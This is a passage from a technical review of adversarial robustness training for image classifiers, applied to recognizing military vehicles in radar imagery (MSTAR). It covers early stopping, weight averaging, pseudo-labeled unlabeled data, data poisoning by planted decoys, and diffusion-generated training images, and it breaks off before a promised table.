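Early stopping is the simplest remedy. The laboratory sets some training images aside, attacks them after every epoch and keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and obtained 53.1 percent robust accuracy on the test set. The best checkpoint of the run, which they could identify only from the test set, reached 53.3 percent.

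They compared this with other common remedies, using the same small network and tuning each remedy separately. The table shows their errors converted to robust accuracies. The "best" column again comes from looking at the test set.

| Remedy | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights (ℓ1) | 47.0% | 51.4% |
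| Penalty on squared weights (ℓ2, or weight decay) | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout (blanking a square of each image) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 500,000 pseudo-labeled photographs | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Training with the extra photographs was the only method that did much better than early stopping alone. It still required early stopping, because robust accuracy fluctuated by several points between epochs at the end of training.

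Weight averaging costs almost nothing to add. Alongside the network, the trainer keeps a second set of parameters $\theta'$ and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta.$$

The averaged network is the one to deploy, because it is usually more robust than any single checkpoint and depends less on the exact stopping point. Early stopping is still needed. Rebuffi and colleagues found that the averaged network also deteriorates, though more slowly, as overfitted parameters enter the average. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also describes weight averaging and early stopping as partial remedies.

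A small training set needs a lower $\tau$ than usual. Rebuffi and colleagues used 0.999, which averages the parameters over roughly the last 1,000 steps, or about 10 epochs of CIFAR-10 with their batches of 512 images. On MSTAR's 2,747 images, with batches of 128, 1,000 steps take about 47 epochs, so the average would include many outdated parameters. A $\tau$ of 0.995 would shorten the average to about nine epochs.

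Ordinary weight penalties did badly in the table, and shrinking the network doesn't solve the problem either. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their large CIFAR-10 network, its robust accuracy rose from 56.8 to 58.2 percent at its best point in training and from 48.6 to 51.2 percent at the end. Recent work has had more success with softer labels, which penalize the network less for being unsure.

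*Regularizing Hard Examples* softens each label according to the difficulty of the image. It trains normally for 90 epochs, measuring difficulty by how often the network misclassifies each unaltered training image. After that, the easiest image keeps its full label, and harder ones get weaker labels. If the hardest image is labeled 80 percent "T-72", with the other 20 percent spread evenly over the remaining classes, an image half as hard would be labeled 90 percent "T-72".

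On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy from 51.8 to 54.0 percent, and adding weight averaging raised it to 55.9 percent. An older combination of weight averaging and distillation, in which a trained network supplies the soft labels, reached 53.5 percent in the same comparison. These gains are probably in addition to those from early stopping, because the baseline is about as robust under PGD as the best checkpoint Rice and colleagues found for the same architecture.

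The test most relevant to vehicles used STL-10, a set of photographs with only 500 labeled training images per class. The method raised robust accuracy there from 33.1 to 34.8 percent with PGD training and from 33.2 to 36.1 percent with TRADES. Deleting the hardest tenth of the images instead made no difference with PGD training and added 1.7 points with TRADES.

Softening labels is also safer than deleting images from a vehicle set. In a class of 40 tank images, the hard ones may be the only views from the front or rear. Even on CIFAR-10, deleting the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered standard accuracy by 2.5 points. Yu and colleagues also keep every image. Their method raises the loss of images that have become too easy, and they report that it eliminates robust overfitting.

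Another approach changes the attack used in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA, in which the attacker and the trainer optimize different quantities. The attacker tries to push a wrong class ahead of the correct one, while the trainer lowers the usual loss. With early stopping, BETA was about as robust as PGD, TRADES and MART. At the last checkpoint it was much more robust than they were, because it showed no robust overfitting. This would be valuable for a laboratory that can't spare validation images to decide when to stop. But the attack searches each wrong class separately, so the computation it needs grows with the number of classes.

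Rebuffi and colleagues showed in 2021 that augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, helps when combined with weight averaging. A year earlier, neither cutout nor mixup had beaten early stopping. The best technique was CutMix, which replaces a rectangle in one image with a piece of another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. It added 3.1 points of robust accuracy over ordinary random cropping, and a larger network trained this way reached 60.1 percent without extra images. CutMix alone hardly changed the best checkpoint, but it stopped robust accuracy from falling afterward, so the average combined many good checkpoints instead of one good checkpoint and the worse ones that followed.

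On MSTAR, CutMix could encourage a network to recognize vehicles by the ground around them. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every MSTAR image, and a network trained on the surrounding ground still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time. A CutMix rectangle from the corner of a T-72 image contains only ground, so labeling the mixed image as partly "T-72" would reinforce this shortcut. Taking rectangles only from the central area that contains the vehicle should avoid the problem, though nobody appears to have tested this.

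After these steps, the remaining option is more data, either unlabeled or generated.

### Robust overfitting on vehicle images

No published study appears to plot robust accuracy by epoch for MSTAR or any other dataset of military vehicles. Published results cover only the finished network, so they don't show whether it was more robust at an earlier epoch. *ARMOR* reports robust accuracies of 75 to 84 percent on MSTAR for three networks trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255, and Wang and colleagues report 89.6 percent under PGD for *FACTUAL*.

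The standard MSTAR test might also hide robust overfitting. Its test images closely resemble the training images, so memorized details could still help a network classify them, even if the network had become steadily less robust on a different T-72. A flat curve on the standard test would therefore be weak evidence that early stopping is unnecessary.

### Holding out 27 images per class

Early stopping needs labeled images that the network doesn't train on. Holding out 10 percent of MSTAR's 2,747 training images removes about 275, or 27 per class, and leaves 2,472 for training.

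With 275 images and a robust accuracy near 80 percent, chance moves the measurement by about 2.4 points either way. The measurement is precise enough to detect an eight-point fall like the one on CIFAR-10, but not to choose between neighboring epochs. Accuracy for single classes is of little use because one image changes it by nearly four points, and a rare launcher with 40 images would contribute only four to the validation set. The laboratory should therefore choose the epoch by accuracy over all classes.

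There are three ways to choose when to stop.

| Method | Images in final training run | Images used to choose the epoch | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | 2,472 | 275 | 1 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 2,747 | 2,747 | 6 |
| Schedule fixed in advance | 2,747 | 0 | 1 |

Checking for robust overfitting takes the least compute with a fixed split. If overfitting occurs, the laboratory can use one more training run to train a second network on all 2,747 images, including those held out, and stop at the same epoch.

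In five-fold cross-validation, the laboratory divides the images into five parts and trains five networks, each with a different part held out. It averages the five curves of robust accuracy, finds the epoch where the average peaks, and trains a sixth network on all the images for that many epochs. This uses every image both to choose the epoch and to train the final network. The best epoch may shift a little, because the final run has 25 percent more images than each of the other five.

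A schedule fixed in advance uses no validation images, but its length has to be guessed. Rice and colleagues trained a network against the single-step attack for 50 epochs, raising the learning rate and then lowering it to zero. Its final robust error was 53.2 percent, slightly better than the 53.7 percent at the best point of a 200-epoch run. The network did worse when trained for fewer epochs and overfitted when trained for more. In remote sensing, *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) uses a fixed schedule of 100 epochs and cuts the learning rate at epochs 90 and 95. This leaves only ten epochs after the first cut, which is when most of the harm from robust overfitting occurred on CIFAR-10. Nobody has shown that either schedule suits radar images of vehicles.

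Cross-validation is probably worth the computation for a set the size of MSTAR, since the images are small. But repeating it for every experiment would increase the 15-run sweep of training budgets in the previous section to 90 runs. A reasonable compromise is to cross-validate once, at the largest budget, where robust overfitting should be worst, and use the resulting schedule for the rest.

How the laboratory splits the images matters as much as how many it holds out. Shaya warns that neighboring views of a vehicle are near-duplicates, which a random split would place in both the training and validation sets. Validation accuracy could then keep rising while the network memorizes. Holding out blocks of neighboring views is better, for example three blocks of nine images per vehicle, each covering about 12 degrees, because only the views at the edges of a block then have a close neighbor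 in the training set. Laboratories that expand the set with random crops, as in *FACTUAL*, should split the originals first. Otherwise almost every validation crop will come from an image that also has crops in the training set.

Even with blocks, the validation images show the same vehicle on the same ground as the training images. On ATRNet-STAR, Shaya's network scored 96.8 percent on held-out images from the scenes it had trained on and 22.8 percent on new scenes. These are standard accuracies, but there is no reason to expect robust accuracy to carry over any better. If the set includes a second vehicle of some class or a second site, those images make a much better validation set than more views of the first. In the version of MSTAR with variants, the laboratory could hold out one T-72 and one BMP-2.

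The validation attack can take fairly little compute. Ten steps of PGD on 275 images take about a seventh as much gradient computation as one epoch of seven-step adversarial training on the other 2,472.

### Choosing the checkpoint on the test set

The standard MSTAR split has no validation set. Attacking the test images after every epoch and reporting the best result overstates accuracy, because the test images helped to pick the network. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 1,000 held-out images, the difference was only 0.2 points, but that test set has 10,000 images, and the difference could be larger on MSTAR's smaller test set.

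The bias grows as the test set shrinks. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 80 percent. If their errors were independent, the highest-scoring checkpoint would score nearly 84 percent on a test set of 275 images. Real checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors, so the bias would be smaller, but it could still exceed the gain from most of the remedies above. The same bias arises when a laboratory uses the test set to choose between remedies, or to set the strength of weight averaging or label softening. The laboratory should make all of these choices using the validation images, and attack the test images only once, after those choices are final.

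## Adding unlabeled sensor images

Drones and reconnaissance aircraft record far more images than analysts have time to label. In theory, unlabeled images can supply nearly all the extra data that robust training needs, and on everyday photographs they have raised robust accuracy by seven percentage points or more. Reconnaissance imagery is harder to use because most of it shows no target, so a laboratory has to find the vehicles in it first.

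### Why stability needs no label

Robust error has two parts, standard error and susceptibility. Measuring standard error requires labels, but susceptibility can be measured without them by comparing the network's answers before and after an attack. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) use this split in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* to argue that unlabeled images can make a network stable while labeled ones make it accurate.

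Unstable predictions also account for most of the error, as Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* In the adversarially trained network they cite, attacks caused about three times as many errors on CIFAR-10 test images as the network made without them.

Some labels are still necessary, since a network can be perfectly stable under attack while giving every image the same label. One method trains normally on the labeled images and, on the unlabeled ones, penalizes any difference between the network's output before and after an attack. It usually works better to give each unlabeled image a pseudo-label, which is a label assigned by another network, and keep it fixed during training. With the same 500,000 extra photographs, Carmon and colleagues reached 56.5 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the penalty and 62.5 percent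 with fixed pseudo-labels. They suggest that a network in the middle of robust training is not accurate enough for its own outputs to serve as training targets.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues call their method robust self-training. It has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labeled images.
2. Run that network on the unlabeled images and record its answers as pseudo-labels.
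3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets together.

With $n$ labeled images $x_i$ and $\tilde n$ unlabeled images $\tilde x_j$ whose pseudo-labels are $\tilde y_j$, the third step minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{\text{rob}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)+w\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde n}L_{\text{rob}}(\theta,\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j).$$

The robust loss $L_{\text{rob}}$ can come from any form of adversarial training, and Carmon and colleagues used TRADES. The weight $w$ keeps a large unlabeled set from outweighing the labeled one. On CIFAR-10 they filled half of every batch with labeled images, which amounts to $w=0.1$ because there were ten times as many unlabeled images.

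The first network doesn't have to be robust, because it only sees unaltered images. Ordinary training suits it better because it gives higher standard accuracy, 96 percent on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) attributes the benefit to the final network copying an accurate network on many more images while also learning to keep its predictions stable when those images are altered. In a regression example from the paper, robust self-training had lower robust error than either ordinary or adversarial training on the labeled data alone.

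### All the extra examples can be unlabeled

Carmon and colleagues proved that this works in the Gaussian model used earlier to estimate sample sizes. The learner averages $n_0$ labeled examples, just enough for a rough ordinary classifier, and uses the result to pseudo-label the rest. It then averages the pseudo-labeled examples in the same way. The robust error is at most 0.1 percent if

$$\tilde n\ge n_0\cdot288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}},$$

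provided that $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is large enough. For a 128 by 128 image with $n_0=1$ and $\varepsilon=1/4$, this is $288\times\tfrac1{16}\times128$, or about 2,300 unlabeled images. The corresponding formula for labeled examples gave 32.

Most of that 72-fold difference arises because the proof is conservative. If a share $p$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the wrong ones cancel some of the right ones, and the signal in the average shrinks to $1-2p$ times its full size. To compensate, the learner needs about $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many images. The proof allows for $p$ as high as 42 percent, which alone requires 36 times as many. In the worked example, a classifier trained on one image is wrong only 16 percent of the time, so about 70 unlabeled images can replace 32 labeled ones.

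Uesato and colleagues independently proved that one label plus a number of unlabeled images proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough. Zhai and colleagues use a different procedure that needs no pseudo-labels. It finds the direction in which the unlabeled images vary most, which is roughly the line joining the two class averages, and then uses one labeled image to decide which end belongs to which class. Their proof requires a number of unlabeled images proportional to $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. Ignoring constants, that is 16,384 images instead of 128.

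### Results on photographs

Carmon and colleagues took their 500,000 extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. Robust self-training reached 62.5 percent robust accuracy, compared with 55.4 percent for the best earlier network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Standard accuracy also rose, from 84.9 to 89.7 percent.

Researchers can measure how much missing labels reduce robust accuracy by hiding the labels of a fully labeled set and later restoring them. Both 2019 teams did this, and the table gives their robust accuracies. The budgets and attacks differ from row to row.

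| Images | Source | Labeled only | With unlabeled images | With all labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 73,000 labeled and 531,000 unlabeled | Carmon and colleagues | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labeled and 60,000 unlabeled | Uesato and colleagues | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labeled and 32,000 unlabeled | Uesato and colleagues | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |

Restoring the true labels added less than two points in every row. A small gain was expected on the larger SVHN set, where only 1.6 percent of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

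In one early study, Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 web images to the full CIFAR-10 set and beat a TRADES network of similar size by five points under a 20-step attack. Under a stronger attack, the lead shrank to 0.8 points (53.4 against 52.6 percent), although a much deeper network reached 56.3 percent.

Later work with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, supports the larger gains. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports 58.6 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 Tiny Images and 49.2 percent without them. The baseline may be a little weak, since Uesato and colleagues measured 52.6 percent for TRADES under a comparably strong attack, but the gain over that figure would still be about six points.

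The method has also improved for small labeled sets. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and hid those of the other 46,000. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.4 percent for TRADES on the labeled images alone, 42.9 percent for robust self-training and 52.2 percent for their method. Part of the improvement comes from a stronger training attack, which also pushes the network's internal representation of an image away from those of other images the network assigns to the same class. The rest comes from better pseudo-labels. They trained the labeling network on the unlabeled images too, using Mean Teacher, an existing semi-supervised method, and its standard accuracy was 88.0 percent instead of 78.9.

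Zhang and colleagues also tested two datasets with 100 classes and only 100 labels per class, closer to what a vehicle laboratory might have. On CIFAR-100, their method raised robust accuracy from 11.3 to 21.9 percent. On small ImageNet pictures, even with 116,100 unlabeled images, robust accuracy rose only from 1.4 to 7.3 percent. A ten-class vehicle problem should be easier than either, but these results show that unlabeled images can't always make up for a shortage of labels.

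### When most images show no target

A pseudo-labeling network assigns a vehicle class to every image, even one of bare ground. Carmon and colleagues represent such irrelevant images as pure noise in the Gaussian model. If only a share $\alpha$ of the images is relevant, the signal in the average shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$. Shrinking the noise by the same factor takes $1/\alpha^2$ times as many images in total, or $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant ones. They also prove that self-training can't avoid this increase.

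The table continues the 128 by 128 example. The last column shows how many unlabeled images match 32 labeled ones, based on calculating the errors directly for a typical labeled image.

| Share showing a target | Total images, by the theorem's formula | Relevant images among them | Total images, calculated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,300 | 2,300 | about 70 |
| 10% | 230,000 | 23,000 | about 7,000 |
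| 1% | 23 million | 230,000 | no number is enough |

The 23 million is an extrapolation, because the theorem requires $\alpha^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ to exceed some constant, and here it is 0.013. The direct calculation gives a worse result. The pseudo-label of a pure-noise image depends on how its noise happens to line up with the first classifier's weights, so including the image in the average pulls the new weights toward the old ones, including their errors. Adding more images doesn't weaken this pull. When 1 percent of the images are relevant, the pull is about ten times as strong as the signal, and the robust error levels off near 58 percent. When 10 percent are relevant, the two are about equal, and the errors average out well enough.

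Neural networks tolerated irrelevant images better in experiments by Carmon and colleagues, who mixed relevant and random web images in different proportions, always 500,000 in total. With 80 percent relevant images, robust accuracy was about as high as with the cleanest set, and with 50 percent it still improved noticeably. Entirely irrelevant images neither helped nor hurt. But even a mixture with 20 percent relevant images contains 100,000 of them, twice as many images as the labeled set. A laboratory whose cut-outs are 99 percent empty ground is well outside the range they tested.

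The practical approach is to filter the images before pseudo-labeling, as Carmon and colleagues did for their main result. They trained a classifier on the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh for everything else, then kept the 50,000 images it assigned most confidently to each of the ten. They estimate that 90 to 95 percent of the images they kept were relevant. The prescreening and discrimination stages of a radar recognizer already do similar filtering. Suppose 1 percent of cut-outs show a vehicle and the filter passes 90 percent of those. If it also passes 5 percent of the empty cut-outs, about 15 percent of what remains is relevant, but if it passes only 1 percent of them, the relevant share rises to nearly half.

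A filter that keeps only confident detections tends to drop images of vehicles under netting or trees, which may be the most useful ones for training a robust recognizer. Analysts could recover some of these images by checking the borderline detections, which takes less time than labeling everything.

Carmon and colleagues also removed near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images from the web collection. For vehicles, the equivalent is to leave out every frame from the flights that supplied the test images.

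A laboratory may not need all the images that remain after filtering. Ghosh and colleagues group images by the network's internal representation and favor images almost equally far from the two nearest group centers. These images are likely to lie near a boundary between classes. Training on a fifth of the 500,000 Tiny Images, chosen this way and mixed with some easier ones, gave a robust accuracy of 57.8 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for a random fifth and 58.6 percent for the whole set. Training took about 15 hours instead of 28. The method could backfire on unfiltered reconnaissance imagery, because a patch of scrub that resembles no vehicle may also lie between two groups.

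### Images from other sensors and places

Unlabeled images often come from a different sensor, season or region than the labeled ones. Uesato and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch by adding 32,000 unlabeled images to 4,000 labeled ones. Robust accuracy was 54.1 percent when the unlabeled images came from CIFAR-10 itself and 48.6 percent when they were filtered web pictures. Both were well above the 32.5 percent from the labeled images alone.

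Adding more web images eventually lowered accuracy. When Uesato and colleagues went from 200,000 to 500,000 images, robust accuracy under the 20-step attack fell from 62.2 to 58.0 percent, and standard accuracy from 85.9 to 78.3 percent. They blame the lower-ranked images, more of which belonged to none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues used 500,000 web images successfully. Their filter had a class for irrelevant images, while Uesato and colleagues combined search keywords with the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The filtering may explain the different results, though the two teams' training methods also differed.

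To detect COVID-19, Ghosh and colleagues combined 852 labeled chest X-rays, a set nearly as small as a vehicle laboratory's, with several thousand unlabeled X-rays from another source. The budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the usual 8/255. Robust accuracy was highest, at 58 percent, when they used all the unlabeled images. The two classes were equally common in the labeled set, so always giving the same answer would score about 50 percent.

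A change of scene can also ruin the pseudo-labels. If a laboratory used Shaya's ATRNet-STAR network to label images from a new site, more than three quarters of the labels would probably be wrong.

### How many wrong pseudo-labels are tolerable

Uesato and colleagues varied the share of wrong pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10 from 7 to 48 percent by training the labeling network on fewer and fewer images. Robust accuracy hardly changed up to 23 percent, and at 48 percent it was 6.3 points above the best result without unlabeled images. In a parallel experiment with ordinary training, standard accuracy dropped by nearly 0.8 points for each additional percent of wrong labels. Robust training probably suffers less because an image with the wrong label can still teach the network to give the same answer for slightly altered versions of it.

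Carmon and colleagues tested label scarcity in a similar way. With 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels and about 540,000 unlabeled images, robust self-training did better than the best method that used all 50,000 labels and no extra images. With 2,000 labels, it came within two points of that method. That is about 200 labels per class, slightly fewer than MSTAR has, but the result overstates how well the method works with so few labels, because the filter that selected the web images was trained on all 50,000.

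For vehicles, the kind of labeling mistake matters as well as the number. If the labeling network regularly mislabels T-62s as T-72s, the final network will learn to make the same mistake, even on adversarially perturbed images. A laboratory can check for this by having an analyst label 200 randomly chosen cut-outs from the pseudo-labeled set. If 30 of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 10 and 20 percent, which the CIFAR-10 results suggest is tolerable. If most of those 30 errors are between the same two types of tank, it would be better to label more images of both before training the final network.

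### Rare classes

In the Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues' guarantee for self-training holds however unequal the two classes are. On real data, most pseudo-labels for a rare class can still be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicle cut-outs show a missile launcher, the rest show trucks, and the labeling network labels 95 percent of each class correctly. It labels 95 launchers correctly but also labels 495 trucks as launchers, so 84 percent of its launcher labels are wrong.

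Taking the same number of images for every class makes this worse, because the filter has to accept doubtful images to fill the quota for a rare class. Carmon and colleagues took 50,000 per class, and many of the images labeled "frog" or "deer" showed neither animal. A laboratory could instead set a confidence threshold for each class and accept that some classes will gain few images. For the launcher, an analyst could check all 590 candidates in an afternoon, and keeping the correct ones would more than triple the labeled set of 40.

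### Planted images

An opponent who expects to be watched can influence the training set by choosing what to leave in view. This form of data poisoning is hard to rule out because the most useful images show the opponent's own vehicles on ground the opponent controls. None of the experiments above included planted images, and random label errors are a much milder problem than errors an opponent chooses.

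In the Gaussian example, a signal of about 0.68 remains in each pixel after pseudo-labeling, while the noise in a single image is 11.3. Decoys would cancel the signal at one pixel if they made up 2 percent of the images, the network labeled them all as one class, and each had that pixel shifted toward the other class by three times the noise level. A real opponent might get a similar effect by fixing a reflector at the same spot on every decoy truck. Adversarial training does not protect against this, because it guards against changes to an image after the network has learned what a truck looks like.

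A laboratory can limit the damage by capping the number of cut-outs it accepts from any one site or flight. It can also train one network with each new batch and one without it, then compare the two on labeled images it recorded itself. A batch that lowers accuracy on one class is worth inspecting, but this test would miss a decoy that affects the network only when a particular reflector is present.

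### Trying it on vehicle images

All the experiments above used photographs or X-rays, so we can only infer that their results apply to radar and infrared images of vehicles. A laboratory can hide labels, as the 2019 teams did, to test the method on MSTAR. It could keep 50 labels per class, hide the other 2,247 and train three networks: one adversarially on the 500 labeled images, one by robust self-training on all the images, and one adversarially with all the labels restored. But MSTAR's images are so similar that the pseudo-labels would be unrealistically accurate.

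The version of MSTAR with variants allows a harder test. The laboratory could label images of one T-72 and one BMP-2, add about 230 unlabeled images of a second vehicle of each type, and test on a third. If robust accuracy on the third vehicles rises, the network is learning something about each type from the unlabeled images, not just about one vehicle.

The number of images to collect is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues found that adding 40,000 unlabeled images made the network slightly worse than adding none, perhaps because they hadn't adjusted the training settings. They got about half of their gain from 100,000 unlabeled images, twice the size of the labeled set, and the full gain from ten times the size of the labeled set. For MSTAR's 2,747 labeled images, those ratios give about 5,500 and 27,000 vehicle cut-outs. If one cut-out in a hundred shows a vehicle and the filter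 finds 90 percent of them, collecting 27,000 means searching three million, and more if some are near-duplicate video frames. Laboratories with large radar archives can also use them to pretrain a network, which may help most with classes that have only a few labeled images.

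## Adding images from generative models

A laboratory with no unlabeled images to add can train a generative model on the images it already has and use it to generate new ones. On CIFAR-10, this has raised robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. But those generative models learned from 5,000 images per class, and one trained on 20 images of a tank may do little more than copy them.

### How a diffusion model makes training images

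Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, the computer takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $z$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,z.$$

The fraction $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so later steps contain more noise. A network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise by reducing its squared error. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. Each random start leads to a different image.

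In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) applied robust self-training to CIFAR-10, replacing the unlabeled photographs with images from a generator trained on the labeled ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a generator that takes the class as an input, so each image came with a label. For their set of one million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

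### Why it can help without new measurements

A generative model makes its images from the training images and random numbers, so they can't add facts about a vehicle that the training images lack. They can still help if adversarial training leaves some of the information in the training images unused. This evidently happens on CIFAR-10, because training a generator on the same 50,000 photographs and adding its images makes the network much more robust.

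One explanation, from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), is that generated images "help densify the image manifold", meaning they fill gaps between the training images. Gowal and colleagues checked this by finding each new image's nearest neighbor among equal numbers of training, test and new images. Blends of two training images (mixup) were closest to a training image 90 percent of the time. Diffusion images were closest to a training image 29 percent of the time and to a test image just as often, so they were not just variations on the training set.

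Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points by adding a million very blurry images, drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the pixels of each class. They prove that a network of unlimited size doesn't need realistic generated images if the pseudo-labels are accurate on realistic images, the generator doesn't produce images that fool the labeling network, and every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing. A small network, such as one that has to fit on a drone, needs better images. When 99 percent of the training images were blurry samples, a large network beat a small one by 17 points.

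Another explanation is that generated images prevent memorization. Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images while keeping the number of training updates fixed. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
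| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting disappeared at 500,000 generated images, ten times the size of the original set. The best checkpoint also improved by eight points, which early stopping alone can't explain. Less memorization before the peak may explain part of this gain, since the network saw each original photograph about 120 times instead of 400. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from better coverage.

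A generator can also add information from images outside the training set. Wang and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training photographs each. Robust accuracy was 21.6 percent without generated images, 23.4 percent with images from a generator trained on the same photographs, and 31.3 percent with images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet. ImageNet includes more photographs of the same 200 classes, so most of that gain came from the additional photographs. For vehicles, the equivalent would be a generator trained on other images of the same tank.

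A generator doesn't always need outside data to help when classes are this small. CIFAR-100 also has 500 images per class, and a network trained with images from a generator that had seen only CIFAR-100 reached 38.7 percent robust accuracy, compared with 30.0 percent for an earlier network of the same design trained without generated images.

### Image quality and the scaling laws

Gowal and colleagues reached 66.1 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 million generated images, up from a previous best of 57.1 percent without outside data. Two years later, Wang and colleagues reached 70.7 percent with 50 million images from a better generator.

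The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of real and generated images in the features of a network trained on photographs. A lower FID is better. When Wang and colleagues made images with only five denoising steps, the FID was 35.5 and robust accuracy was 57.8 percent. With ten steps, the FID was 2.5 and accuracy was 62.8 percent, and with twenty, they were 1.8 and 63.4 percent. Very poor images therefore lowered robust accuracy by several points, while the last refinements added little. FID also misses something that matters for robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues got 60.7 percent with diffusion images but 58.2 percent with images from StyleGAN2, a different type of generator, even though the StyleGAN2 images had a slightly better FID.

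Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, included image quality in a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test images. With $N$ parameters, $D$ training images and an FID of $F$, one version is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B(1+F)^{r}}{D^{q}}+E(1+F)^{s},$$

where the other letters are constants fitted to many training runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither changes the third. A poor generator therefore sets a floor that no number of images can get below. In the fit, the floor was 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76.

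Image quality also affects how best to use more computing power. With good images, a tenfold increase in computation is best used to train a network about 3.6 times as large on 2.7 times as many images. With the worst generator, the best combination was a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. A laboratory with a weak generator can therefore expect little benefit from generating more images.

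Following these laws, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7 percent with 500 million training samples. They also reached 71.6 percent with the same computing budget as the earlier 70.7 percent record and a network less than a third as large.

### A plateau near 90 percent

The same laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited computation and perfect images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 processors of the time. The prediction assumes the same type of network and training, so a better method could reach it sooner or change the limit.

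Part of the limit may come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network to three team members and GPT-4. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of these raters could still recognize the original class. In some, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of a different class. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90 percent, close to the predicted plateau. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7 to 79.5 percent.

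Three raters from the same team are a small sample, and they got more than a tenth of the unaltered images wrong. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a perturbation can easily obscure what they show. A budget of 8/255 might leave the class of a larger radar image clear, or it might erase the faint reflections that distinguish two tanks. An analyst could find out which by labeling a sample of successful attacks.

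The highest robust accuracy in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July compilation of the public RobustBench leaderboard, is 75.3 percent. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) achieved it by modifying the 73.7 percent network, without adding images. The method replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This also blocks the gradients that many attacks follow, so some of the gain might come from a weaker attack.

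The leaderboard models in the compilation date from 2024 or earlier. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) came close to the record with 75.0 percent in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used 50 million generated images, a different type of network and a very long training run.

### Learning from the generator's internal features

A generator may be useful even without its images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a classifier to represent attacked images in a similar way to a diffusion model. The diffusion model receives the unattacked image with a little noise, and its parameters stay fixed. The training loss becomes

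$$L_{\text{rob}}-\lambda\cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\,r(x_t)\big),$$

where $h$ and $r$ are the internal features of the classifier and the diffusion model, $g$ is a small network that translates between them, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the match. Each cell in the table shows the CIFAR-10 result without the match, then with it.

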